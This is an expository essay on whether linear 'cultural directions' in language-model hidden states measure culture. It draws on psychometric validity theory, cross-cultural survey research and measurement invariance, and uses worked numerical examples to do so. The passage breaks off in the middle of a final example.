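# Do Cultural Directions in Language Models Measure Culture?

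## Directions in language models and what it means to measure something with them

A cultural direction is a line through the internal states of a language model that researchers take to represent a cultural or political category, such as traditional versus progressive. They compute the line from example texts written for each pole. They use it to score new texts, to place the model itself on the scale, or to push the model's answers toward one pole. The method takes little compute because it needs no retraining. It is unclear whether the line captures how the model organises the category, a stereotype about the groups that people associate with it, or just the wording of the examples.

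In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned questions from the World Values Survey into dilemmas. The survey asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarized its answers in a chart with two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and one from survival to self-expression. In one dilemma, based on a question about the importance of religion, the model must support or oppose a company's proposal to replace religious holidays with elective ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the dilemmas, and the researchers kept 600. They used half of them to compute a direction for each axis. On the other half, three small open models gave answers that leaned toward the secular-rational pole, more strongly than when they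 were asked the survey questions directly.

The models scored as "secular-rational", which can only loosely be called "progressive", and the result changed when the researchers changed how they asked. Dang and colleagues calculated the scores from the probabilities the models gave to answers "A" and "B", and used the direction only to change those answers. Other researchers read scores directly from a direction, which adds further steps between the score and the claim.

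### From hidden states to scores

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a piece of text as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and this list is the hidden state, written h. (Strictly, there is one list for each word or part of a word; researchers average them or take the last.)

To get a direction, a researcher writes contrast pairs, which are matched texts, one for each pole. In the study by Dang and colleagues the two texts of a pair share the same dilemma and differ only in the option at the end. The researcher runs every text through the model, averages the hidden states for each pole and subtracts:

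v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ comes from the progressive texts and h⁻ from the traditional ones. With matched pairs, the difference in means equals the average difference within pairs, so anything both texts in a pair contribute equally to their hidden states cancels. Any consistent difference between the progressive and traditional texts stays in v, whether or not the researcher intended to include it.

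A projection score tells how far a new text lies along the line:

s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers of the two lists and adding the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so a researcher who reports that something "scores as progressive" has picked a reference point, such as the midpoint between the two pole averages. A different reference point can reverse the label.

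A linear probe is slightly more general. It learns a weight for each number in the hidden state h from labelled texts, and its score is s = w · h + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. The difference of means is one simple way to choose w; logistic regression, which fits the weights to predict the labels, is another. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen progressive text scores above a randomly chosen traditional one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC on texts outside the probe's training data shows decodability, meaning that the hidden states carry enough information to predict the label.

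Researchers compare two directions u and v using cosine similarity, (u · v) / (‖u‖‖v‖). It equals 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

Steering uses the same line to intervene. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the hidden state at one or more layers with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes toward the progressive pole, a negative one toward the traditional pole.

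### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. The first rises with support for social change and the second with the amount of religious vocabulary. A researcher writes two contrast pairs. In one, the progressive text is at (6, 1) and the traditional text at (1, 5). In the other, they are at (4, 1) and (1, 3). The progressive texts average (5, 1) and the traditional texts average (1, 4), so the difference is v = (4, −3), which has length 5.

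The progressive texts score 4.2 and 2.6, and the traditional texts score −2.2 and −1.0. Every progressive text scores higher than every traditional one, so the AUROC is 1. The midpoint between the pole averages scores 0.9.

Suppose a sermon in favour of ordaining women is at (5, 6). Its support for change equals the progressive average, but its score is 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 6 = 0.4, which falls on the traditional side of the midpoint. The same argument in secular language, at (5, 1), scores 3.4. The stance is identical, so the difference of 3.0 comes from vocabulary alone, on a scale where the two pole averages are 5 apart. This happens even though v's cosine similarity with the pure "support for change" axis is 0.8, which seems high.

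Steering along a mixed direction changes both features. With α = 0.5, a hidden state at (3, 4) moves to (5, 2.5), toward social change and away from religious vocabulary. A researcher who looked only for the change in stance would count the intervention as a success and miss the change in vocabulary.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives the general argument by comparing two scores, T and T + kN, where k is between 0 and 1. T is 1 if a text belongs to the target category and 0 otherwise. N is 1 or 0 in the same way for a nuisance attribute, meaning something distinct from the target that may occur along with it. The mixed score is at least 1 for every text in the category and at most k, which is less than 1, for every text outside it. Both scores therefore rank the texts perfectly, so ranking accuracy can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires texts in which the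 nuisance varies while the category stays fixed, because only the mixed score then changes.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all the features a network uses, while the weak form covers only some of them.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Much of this literature assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools, without testing it. The weak form is also hard to refute, because its failure for one feature does not rule it out for others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses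 that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

Lee and colleagues take three claims from earlier work that are useful to distinguish for measurement: all contrast pairs for a concept lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can read the concept, and adding a vector can change it. A mathematical result unifies the three, but Lee and colleagues point out that it covers only the model's last layer. Researchers who probe or steer in the middle layers, where effects for attributes like sentiment tend to peak, therefore have to show each claim separately. They also need experiments to find out whether a single line is enough for a cultural category at all.

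A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the feature. In an experiment on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when the stones were labelled "black" and "white", but 99% on the same network when the labels were "mine" and "yours". By analogy, a weak probe for "progressive" may mean only that the model uses different categories from the researcher's. A strong probe shows that the researcher's labels can be recovered from the model, but the model may be using a closely related distinction instead.

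### Constructs, reliability and validity

Calling v "progressiveness" adds a claim that the arithmetic does not establish. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) give that name to the habit of renaming a geometric property as a social concept without enough validation. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, the factors underlying representations learned without labels can be rotated into mixtures of one another that fit the data exactly as well, so the data alone cannot identify the factor of interest. The proof does not strictly apply to contrast pairs, because they supply labels, but whether v measures progressiveness then depends heavily on the pairs.

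Psychologists faced the same difficulty with personality tests. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that shows in their test performance. Construct validation is needed when researchers accept no single criterion as an adequate definition of the attribute. In the paper's example, a test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic aspiration. Further studies find that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but negligibly with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation. The negligible correlations matter as much as the high ones, because a measure of academic aspiration should have correlated with those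 last three variables.

They add that a scale of attitudes toward the church should separate churchgoers from other people, and that failing to do so would count heavily against it. But they warn that too clean a separation is also suspicious, because the two groups' attitudes overlap. Similarly, a "progressive" direction that separated every speech by one party from every speech by its rival would look more like a party detector than a measure of progressive views.

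Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the test itself. The sentence "the model scores as progressive" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the score describes a text, the model or a human population. A newspaper editorial's projection onto a direction describes the editorial. A claim about the model requires hidden states or answers recorded when the model itself takes a position, and a claim about a human population requires data on that population. Messick allows scores to describe groups, situations and objects as well as people, so his framework can be applied to texts and models if the researcher states which one the score describes.

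Messick names two problems that can make an interpretation fail, and a direction can easily have both. In construct underrepresentation, the measure is too narrow, as when all the contrast pairs for "progressive" concern religion and none concern wages or immigration. In construct-irrelevant variance, the measure also picks up something outside the construct, as the toy direction did with religious vocabulary.

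In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) applied these ideas to computational systems. They distinguish validity from reliability, which is whether similar inputs yield similar outputs. In one of their cases, a statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave a respected New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. We can check a direction's reliability by recomputing v from new pairs and seeing whether texts keep roughly the same order. A valid direction must pass this check, but passing shows fairly little, because the flawed direction in the toy example would come out nearly the same every time if the new pairs had the same flaw.

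Establishing validity takes several kinds of evidence. Content evidence is about whether the examples cover the category and nothing else. Dang and colleagues had two people and a language model judge their 300 test dilemmas for topic, neutrality between the options and realism, and 296 passed by majority vote. This is decent evidence that the dilemmas fit the survey topics, but it doesn't show that those topics cover what people mean by "progressive".

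Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Dang and colleagues asked 65 people in Vietnam both the survey questions and the matching dilemmas, and found a significant relation for six of the ten value markers under at least one statistical test. So the dilemmas partly track the survey in one fairly small human sample, but this doesn't show what the hidden states track. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between poorly validated measures can give false comfort. Two scores for the risk of reoffending will probably agree if both count arrests, and comparing them won't reveal that arrests are a bad stand-in for crimes. A similar problem would arise with two directions computed from pairs that the same language model wrote.

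Discriminant evidence shows that the score stays the same when a different attribute changes and the construct does not. The toy direction fails this test on the sermon. Invariance means that equal scores have the same meaning across groups, languages or settings, and psychometricians distinguish formal levels of it. Consequences are the effects of acting on the scores, including by steering a model that others use. Messick counts a bad outcome against validity only when it results from something the measure missed or wrongly included, and treats an unwelcome outcome from an accurate measure as a policy problem.

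*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler account, in which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. This makes validity a fact about the world instead of a judgment about a body of correlations, and it means researchers should study how the attribute affects the score. In one respect this is easier with language models than with people, because a researcher can edit a text and observe the effect on every layer. The existence requirement is harder to meet, because it is far from obvious that "progressiveness" is a single attribute of a text. Steering also gives limited support for validity in this sense, because it shows that moving along v changes the output, whereas the causal account requires that a change in the category moves the reading along v.

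### Categories without an answer key

There is no answer key for "progressive" as there is for a spelling test, and more careful annotators would not produce one. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argues that the proper use of some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, involves "endless disputes about their proper uses", and that these disputes can be reasonable.

Gallie illustrates this with an imaginary championship in a bowling game. Each team has its own style, built around speed, direction or swerve. There are no points or official judges, and "the champions" are the team that plays best. Each team's supporters call their own side the champions, knowing that others disagree. All of them learned the game from the same admired players but gave different weight to the features of that play. No general principle can settle which team has done best.

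Gallie draws seven conditions from this. People use the concept to praise an achievement. The achievement has several parts, people can reasonably rank those parts differently, and it can change with circumstances in ways nobody could predict. Each party also knows that others contest its use of the concept, and defends that use against theirs. The last two conditions distinguish a contested concept from a confused one. The parties trace their uses to a shared exemplar, and their competition plausibly sustains or improves the achievement. Democracy meets most of these conditions. Some people take it to mean chiefly the majority's power to choose and remove governments, others equal access to office, and others continuous participation by citizens. A country can do well on one of these and badly on another.

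"Progressive" fits this pattern fairly well. People who call themselves progressive use the word as praise, and it combines economic, sexual and religious positions that its users rank differently. "Traditional" and "Western" fit less neatly, since many people use them as plain descriptions, and Gallie suspected that no purely descriptive concept would qualify. This difference hardly matters for measurement, where it is enough that competent users dispute the content and boundaries of all three categories. Gallie also takes seriously the possibility that a disputed word merely conflates two concepts, in which case a researcher could fix the problem by using two directions instead of one.

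Without an agreed answer key, an AUROC of 0.99 shows agreement with whoever supplied the labels. In some traditions of measurement, researchers must first settle on a single understanding of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach prefer the more practical rule that researchers state which understanding they are using. A direction could then be a valid measure of, say, "support for secular public institutions". Critics who reply that this isn't what "progressive" means are disagreeing about values, and more data will not settle that disagreement. The name given to a direction also implies values, and Messick argues that validation should examine such tacit implications. "Secular-rational", for example, seems to imply, without any measurement, that one side is the rational one.

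### Three readings of a direction

Suppose a direction separates its examples well. On the model-structure reading, it follows a distinction that the model uses when it processes text about the category. On the stereotype reading, it follows a generalisation that exaggerates or misstates how members of the groups linked with the category differ from other people. On the template reading, it follows the fixed wording and framing of the contrast pairs.

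A direction can easily pick up the wording of the prompts used to build it, as in a steering method that *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses as a baseline. The method pairs a prompt to answer as someone from a named country who values a given trait with a prompt to answer as "someone with the opposite values". Only the first prompt names a country, so the difference between them can contain the country's name as well as the value.

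Whoever writes the pairs can introduce stereotypes. In a pilot study, *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) took 16 claims from a psychological scale of individualism and collectivism and had a large Qwen model write 20 scenarios with paired reactions for each, for a total of 320 pairs. Psychologists wrote the claims, but the language model wrote the descriptions of how a collectivist reacts. Leaving out country names, as Dang and colleagues did, removes one source of stereotypes, but the writer of the pairs can still introduce them.

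The readings predict different results:

| Test | Model structure | Stereotype | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another author rewrites the pairs in a new format | The direction stays close to the original | It stays close if the new author shares the same picture of the groups | The direction shifts, and accuracy falls outside the old format |
| A text's group label changes but its stated view does not | Little change in score | The score moves toward the pole associated with the group | Little change, unless the pairs themselves named groups |
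| Researchers compare scores with group members' own answers | No firm prediction, since a model's categories may fit people well or badly | Gaps between groups come out too large or in the wrong place | Agreement depends on the format of the texts |
| Researchers steer along the direction | Answers on the category change across many formats | Answers drift toward a caricature of the group | Phrasing changes more than the position taken |

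A direction can fit more than one column. A model that learned from stereotyped text may organise the category around the stereotype, in which case the model-structure and stereotype readings are both true. The direction would then appear however the pairs were rewritten, yet still misdescribe people. Rewriting the pairs tests whether the direction comes from a template, but exposing the stereotype requires data from the people concerned.

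As a simple model of the mixture, one can write the difference within a single pair as

h⁺ − h⁻ = m + g + w + e

where m is the model's own distinction, g the part of the group picture that m does not already contain, w the systematic difference in wording, and e the accidents of that particular pair. Averaging over more pairs shrinks e. It leaves g and w exactly as large as they were, so a direction from ten thousand pairs can be very stable and no closer to the category than a direction from a hundred.

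## Whether these categories are single dimensions among people

A researcher who compares a direction with data from people assumes that people differ along a single dimension. A set of attitudes forms one dimension when a single number per person accounts for nearly all the correlation among their answers. Researchers usually check this with factor analysis, which reduces the correlations among many survey questions to a few underlying scores called factors. If one factor is enough, the direction can be compared with that factor, but if seven are needed, a researcher who reports that the direction agrees with "the human data" has to specify which factor it matches.

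Neither East versus West nor traditional versus progressive fits a single dimension well among individuals. Both fit somewhat better when researchers compare country averages. Moving between these two levels without noticing causes a fair amount of confusion.

### East and West

Much of the psychological research on East and West goes back to *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991), which distinguished two ways people understand themselves. People with an independent view explain their behaviour mainly by their own traits, preferences and abilities. People with an interdependent view see their behaviour as depending on their relationships and on what the other people in them think and feel. The paper opens with the American proverb "the squeaky wheel gets the grease" and the Japanese proverb "the nail that stands out gets pounded down".

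Markus and Kitayama assigned the independent view to a sizable part of American culture and to many Western European cultures. They assigned the interdependent view to a much larger group, which included Japan and other Asian cultures, Africa, Latin America and much of southern Europe. They described general tendencies of whole cultures, suggested that the American prototype might fit White middle-class men best, and allowed that some views of the self might fit neither type. Later researchers often dropped these qualifications.

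To measure individualism, researchers have relied on the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who published *Culture's Consequences* in 1980. Hofstede surveyed IBM employees in 39 nations about what they valued in a job and gave each country a score for individualism. He counted a low score as collectivism, which assumes that the two are opposite ends of one scale. His questions were only loosely related to individualism. Kitayama and Salvador (2023) point out in *Cultural Psychology* that it isn't obvious why wanting enough time for oneself and one's family should count toward individualism, or why wanting training opportunities should count toward collectivism. The scores still separated Western from non-Western countries fairly well.

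Two decades later, researchers still had not tested whether Americans are more individualistic and less collectivistic than other people. *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, 2002) then combined 83 studies that had measured one or both traits by questionnaire. The studies used 27 distinct scales, of which eleven treated individualism and collectivism as a single dimension and sixteen as two separate ones. Some of the international results are below, given as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread among individuals. A positive d means that North Americans scored higher.

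| Compared with the US and Canada | Individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Korea | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| India | 0.29 | −0.56 |
| China | 0.46 | −0.66 |
| Hong Kong | 0.66 | −0.18 |
| Taiwan | 0.77 | −1.06 |
| Germany | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The contrast involves more than one dimension, because the second column is not roughly the first with its sign flipped. Koreans scored lower than North Americans on individualism but no higher on collectivism, while Indians were closer to North Americans on individualism and clearly more collectivistic. On collectivism, the Japanese samples look more like the American ones than the Chinese ones, though this comparison is rough because the studies used different scales. Within the United States, European Americans were no more individualistic than African Americans or Latinos.

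The results for Japan also depended on which questions the researchers asked. In the eleven studies whose individualism scales included items about being unique, Americans scored 0.49 higher than the Japanese. In the four whose scales had no such items, the Japanese scored 0.66 higher. The American lead was 0.82 with items about privacy and 0.12 without them, but only one scale had these items, so something else about that scale might explain the difference.

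The more reliable scales didn't show the expected pattern either. Americans and Japanese did not differ on collectivism scales with low reliability, and Americans scored as more collectivistic on the more reliable ones. Random error can shrink a real difference but can't reverse it. Oyserman and colleagues inferred that the two sets of scales were measuring different things, though both were called collectivism scales.

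They concluded that individualism and collectivism are separate constructs and that any society is likely to have some of each. In *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures*, Fiske (2002) took the results as a challenge to the validity of the constructs, since small changes in scales or samples changed the answers markedly. Over 80% of the studies used undergraduates, who tend to come from richer and more individualistic families, so the gaps between whole populations may be larger than the studies found. This limitation favours the traditional view, but it is hard to see how it would explain why the sign of a gap changes with the choice of questions.

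A better questionnaire might have recovered the single dimension. Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the ‘east–west’ dichotomy*, set out to develop one, first with 2,924 students in 16 nations and then with 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. They ended up with seven dimensions, each contrasting one way of being independent with one way of being interdependent:

- seeing oneself as different from others or similar to them
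- experiencing the self as self-contained or connected
- making decisions by self-direction or with openness to influence
- relying on oneself or depending on others
- behaving consistently across situations or variably
- expressing oneself or keeping harmony
- putting one's own interests first or one's commitments to others

Cultural groups combined these in different ways, depending on their individualism, economic development and religious heritage. Some patterns supported Markus and Kitayama's predictions, but a single contrast did not describe the range of views across world regions.

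Latin America is the clearest case. *Outside the “Cultural Binary”* (Krys, Vignoles and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the scores of 24 of the adult samples. The Latin American samples were more independent than the East Asian ones on five of the seven dimensions, with d between 1.33 and 2.50, and at least as independent on those five as samples from countries of northwestern European heritage. (These values are larger than those in the table partly because they compare sample averages, which vary less than individuals do.) But the Latin American samples were the most open to influence of the three groups on decision-making, and the three groups did not differ on self-containment, so no single ordering of the regions fits all seven dimensions.

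Three other multinational studies, which used an older questionnaire, had similar results. Latin Americans scored highest on independence, even above the Western samples, although their countries are collectivist by Hofstede's scores. They did not differ from East Asians on interdependence, so a general habit of agreeing with statements doesn't easily explain the result. Krys and colleagues also counted the locations in published work on self-construal. Western countries accounted for 42%, Confucian Asia for 39% and Latin America for 3%, so support for a single dimension had come largely from comparisons between the two regions that inspired it.

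Kitayama and Salvador defend the dimension in a revised form. They accept that people outside East Asia often express emotion freely, argue, or guard their own interests, but they deny that this makes them independent. They argue that the meaning of a behaviour depends on the surrounding culture, so no fixed set of traits marks independence everywhere. In West Africa, for example, people watch for enemies within their own group, possibly because they can't easily leave it even when it exploits them. If so, their self-protection comes from interdependence.

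This position is coherent, and Markus and Kitayama had already suggested in 1991 that voicing an opinion may mean something different in an interdependent culture. But if no behaviour or statement marks independence everywhere, nobody can score a questionnaire or a text for independence without already knowing which culture it comes from. It also becomes difficult to say what finding would be evidence against the dimension.

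In *Orientalism* (1978), the literary scholar Edward Said argued that European scholars, novelists and colonial officials had largely produced "the Orient" as a contrasting image of Europe, and that the image helped to justify European rule. His argument is compatible with real average differences between, say, Japan and the United States, but it casts doubt on grouping very different societies at one "Eastern" pole because Europeans had long thought of them together. The differences among China, India and Japan in the table give some support to that doubt. A more recent review in psychology, *Advancing a dynamic approach to cultural psychology beyond stable dichotomies*, similarly argues that two-way comparisons have encouraged researchers to think of cultures as bounded, monolithic and stable.

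### Traditional and progressive

The Inglehart–Welzel map splits what people call "traditional" or "progressive" across two axes, each based on five survey questions. *Inglehart’s values* lists the wording of the questions for the first axis, and the table paraphrases both sets.

| Traditional to secular-rational | Survival to self-expression |
|---|---|
| How important is God in your life? | Do economic and physical security matter more than self-expression and quality of life? |
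| Is abortion ever justifiable? | Is homosexuality ever justifiable? |
| How proud are you of your nationality? | How happy are you? |
| Would greater respect for authority be a good thing? | Have you signed a petition, or would you? |
| Should children learn obedience and religious faith, or independence and determination? | Can you trust most people? |

To build the indices, researchers compute each country's factor scores on the ten variables using varimax rotation, according to *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the dataset. Factor analysis first finds the plane that best captures how countries differ on these variables. Varimax then rotates the plane's two axes, keeping them at right angles, so that each variable depends as much as possible on only one axis.

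Rotating the axes makes them easier to interpret but doesn't change how well they fit the data. The data determine the plane, and the analyst chooses where to place the axes within it. A diagonal line from traditional survival values to secular self-expression values would be about as legitimate a way to describe the countries as either official axis. It might also be closer to what most people mean by "progressive".

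The question about abortion belongs to the first axis and the question about homosexuality to the second, although many people would treat acceptance of both as typically progressive. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) combined the two into a single measure of sexual morality and found an average correlation of 0.41 between them among people in the same national sample. A researcher who reports that something is "more secular-rational" is therefore covering attitudes to abortion but not to homosexuality.

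The names of the axes also cover more than the questions do. According to the World Values Survey, the first axis measures how important religious doctrine is in a society, and the second measures how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. The first description is reasonable, although the axis includes a question about national pride, which isn't a religious doctrine. None of the five questions on the second axis mentions kin. Freedom from obligations to kin might still explain the answers, but supporting that hypothesis would take evidence from outside those five questions.

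Neither axis includes a question about redistribution or who should own businesses. In American politics, "progressive" usually covers both cultural and economic views, and the Malka study tested whether the two are correlated elsewhere. It used World Values Survey data collected between 1989 and 2014 from about 326,000 people in 99 nations. Within each nation, it correlated three measures of cultural conservatism (sexual morality, immigration and women's role in the workforce) with two measures of economic conservatism (social welfare, and private or government ownership of business), giving six pairs.

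For every pair, the average correlation was small and negative, meaning people with right-wing cultural views leaned slightly left on economics. Depending on the pair, the correlation was significantly negative in 34 to 58% of nations and significantly positive in only 7 to 21%. In formerly communist countries, most correlations were negative for each of the six pairs.

The American pattern, in which cultural and economic conservatism go together, appeared mainly among people who followed politics closely in developed or less traditional countries, and even there the relation was only slightly positive or flat. Malka and colleagues suggest that two influences work in opposite directions. People with a strong need for security tend to want the protection that both traditional norms and the state provide, as do people with less income and education. But parties and the media present left-wing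 or right-wing positions as belonging together, and people who follow politics learn to combine them that way.

These measures are crude, since three of the five are single questions and the two questions behind the welfare measure correlate at only 0.22. Such noise pulls correlations toward zero, so the underlying relations may be stronger than the reported ones. But random noise wouldn't make a generally positive relation come out negative in so many countries. Cultural and economic views seem close to unrelated in most populations, with a modest tendency to run in opposite directions. If so, describing someone's politics takes at least two numbers, and a "progressive" scale that mixes the two describes mainly the politically attentive public of some rich countries.

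### Country averages and the people inside countries

The map is a summary of countries, while the correlations between cultural and economic views come from people within countries. Results at one level do not carry over to the other. Suppose three people in each of three countries rate their acceptance of divorce and their support for free markets from 1 to 9:

| Country | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
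|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| B | (4, 6) | (5, 5) | (6, 4) | (5, 5) |
| C | (7, 9) | (8, 8) | (9, 7) | (8, 8) |

The country averages lie on a rising line, so their correlation is +1, but within each country the points lie on a falling line, so the correlation is −1. Pooling all nine people gives a correlation of +0.8, because the differences between countries are much larger than those within them.

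The relation within countries can also vanish. If we replace the three people in country A with four at (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3), and arrange four people the same way around each of the other two averages, the country averages still correlate perfectly. But within any country, a person's view of divorce no longer predicts their view of markets. Both patterns can arise from ordinary causes. For instance, economic growth might raise a whole country's scores on both attitudes, while social class raises its citizens' scores on one and lowers them on the other.

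Hofstede warned that the country scores for individualism could not explain individuals' behaviour. Oyserman and colleagues document that much later research used them that way anyway. Researchers would note that two countries differed in Hofstede's data, compare small groups of students from each, and attribute any difference they found to individualism.

The best argument for a single East–West dimension also relies on country-level data. Kitayama and Salvador observe that Hofstede's individualism correlates with the survival to self-expression axis, and that both correlate with a dimension of autonomy that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz derived separately, from a circular arrangement of values. These correlations are decent evidence that countries can be ordered in roughly one way, but they don't show that individuals can, or that someone who values autonomy more than their neighbours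 also trusts strangers more. Researchers who place or steer a language model on the Inglehart–Welzel map are applying country-level axes to a system that is neither a country nor a person.

### Whether equal scores mean the same thing

Ordering countries by their averages needs a further assumption, that people in different countries use the questions in the same way. For one question and one group, the usual model is

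score = a + b × trait

plus random error. The trait is whatever the question should measure. The slope b is how strongly answers respond to the trait, and the intercept a is the answer that someone with a trait of zero would give on average. Measurement invariance comes in three levels, each stricter than the one before:

- **Configural invariance:** the same questions reflect the same trait in every group, but a and b may differ. Researchers can say that the concept has a similar structure across groups.
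- **Metric invariance:** each question also has the same b in every group. Researchers can compare how the trait relates to other variables, such as age or income.
- **Scalar invariance:** each question has the same a as well. Only then do equal traits lead to equal expected scores, so that researchers can compare averages.

Suppose religiosity averages 5 in two countries. In the first, a = 0 and b = 1, so the average answer is 5. In the second, people feel some pressure to sound devout, so a = 2 and b = 1, and the average answer is 7. Metric invariance holds because b is the same in both countries, but scalar invariance fails because a differs, and a researcher would report a two-point difference in religiosity that does not exist. Now let a = 2.5 and b = 0.5 in the second country. Both countries' answers now average 5, but in the second, a person who is two points more religious than another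 gives an answer only one point higher, so differences among that country's citizens look half their real size.

Researchers can't observe the trait directly, so they can't detect these problems with only one question. With several questions, they can use multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the model to all groups at once, force the slopes to be equal across groups, then the intercepts, and check at each step whether the fit gets much worse. Oyserman and colleagues cite two studies that suggest such problems are a real concern, because Chinese and American respondents seem to use answers such as "very important" differently. This may be because people compare themselves with those around them, so a little individualism stands out more in China and people rate it more extremely.

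Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, applied this kind of test to Inglehart and Welzel's value measures and found that they were not comparable across the survey's full range of countries. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, reached a similar conclusion about Welzel's later index, which combines twelve questions about autonomy, equality, choice and voice. If they are right, a country's position on such a scale reflects both its people's values and how they answer survey questions, in unknown proportions.

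Welzel, Inglehart and colleagues (2021) replied in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* that much of the failure comes from using scales with fixed endpoints. When nearly everyone in a country gives the lowest answer, answers vary little, so the correlations between questions fall even if people understand the questions well.

The correlation between two answers can differ between countries just because the percentages differ. For example, in one country 45% of people accept abortion and 50% accept divorce. In another, 2% accept abortion and 10% accept divorce. In both, everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce, so the two answers are as consistent as these percentages allow. Yet the correlation is 0.90 in the first country and 0.43 in the second. An analyst who saw only the correlations might conclude, without good grounds, that the questions mean something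 different in the second country.

They also argued that an index can be defined as a combination of parts, which then need not correlate in every country. They said researchers should judge an index by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts, and that failing invariance tests made little difference to whether it did.

Meuleman and colleagues (2023) answered each point in *Why Measurement Invariance Is Important in Comparative Research*. Factor models for ordered categories already deal with endpoints, because they treat an answer as a continuous attitude cut at thresholds. A country where few people accept abortion then has a high threshold or a low average attitude. In the example above, such a model would recover a perfect correlation in both countries. The endpoint argument is therefore a good reason to distrust tests that treat answers as continuous, but it doesn't show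 that the indices are comparable.

The appeal to outside variables is weaker because it assumes the comparability in dispute. Suppose people in richer countries feel less pressure to give conventional answers, whatever they privately think. Their scores on a liberal values index would rise with wealth, and since wealth correlates with democracy, the index would correlate with democracy as the theory predicts. Part of that correlation would come from the intercept, a, but researchers would count it as successful validation. Meuleman and colleagues used two examples to show that ignoring failures of invariance can substantially distort conclusions.

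Treating the index as a combination by definition is the most defensible of the three replies, although Meuleman and colleagues found the theoretical case for it weak. Governments use many such indices, including the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income without anyone supposing that a single hidden quantity causes all three. But this reply gives up the idea that one trait lies behind the answers. A direction in a language model that agreed with such an index would match a weighted sum chosen by the index's designers, who could just as legitimately have chosen different weights.

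## How the example pairs shape the direction

A concept direction depends on choices researchers make when they write the contrast pairs, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell what those choices were. A value index depends on similar choices, but its designers publish the questions and weights, so critics can dispute them.

Researchers first choose the two poles. "Traditional versus progressive" and "traditional versus secular" give different directions even if the traditional texts are identical, because subtracting one set from the other keeps whatever distinguishes them. Researchers who use this method also assume that the poles are symmetrical and equally informative. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) questions that assumption for race directions computed from word embeddings, and the same doubt applies to culture. If writers treat the progressive position as the normal way to talk,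 the progressive texts may lack the vocabulary of custom and faith, and the direction would then measure how much of that vocabulary a text contains.

A language model often writes the texts. For *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) asked a Qwen model for workplace dilemmas that each centered on one named value. Two people then checked 20 of them. One judged the value relevant to the central decision in 17 dilemmas and the other in 16, but both judged it relevant in only 14. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a model can miss the intended value even with explicit instructions.

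Researchers also decide what stays fixed within a pair. Dang and colleagues kept the dilemma and changed the option at the end. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, kept much less fixed. They collected models' answers to 26,334 real user questions and sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value. In their example for achievement, the answer that expresses the value is a reply to someone who wants a higher salary, while the other is a reply to someone who wants to stop judging themselves by their productivity. The texts sound natural, but the two sets can differ in topic as well as values.

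Finally, the researcher must choose which tokens (words or parts of words) to read hidden states from. Han and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by steering with directions computed from different parts of the answers. In a Qwen model, a direction averaged over all tokens raised scores on a six-point values questionnaire by 2.43 points. A direction from the first five tokens raised them by 2.10 points, one from the middle five by 0.13 and one from the last five by 0.96. In a Llama model, the all-token direction raised scores by 1.42 points, but the directions from all three short spans lowered them.

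### A worked example with three features

Suppose three numbers describe a text: how traditional its position is, how much religious vocabulary it uses, and how formal it is. A researcher writes four pairs and subtracts the progressive text from the traditional one in each. (This is the reverse of the earlier order, which only flips the sign of the direction.) The differences are

(1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0)

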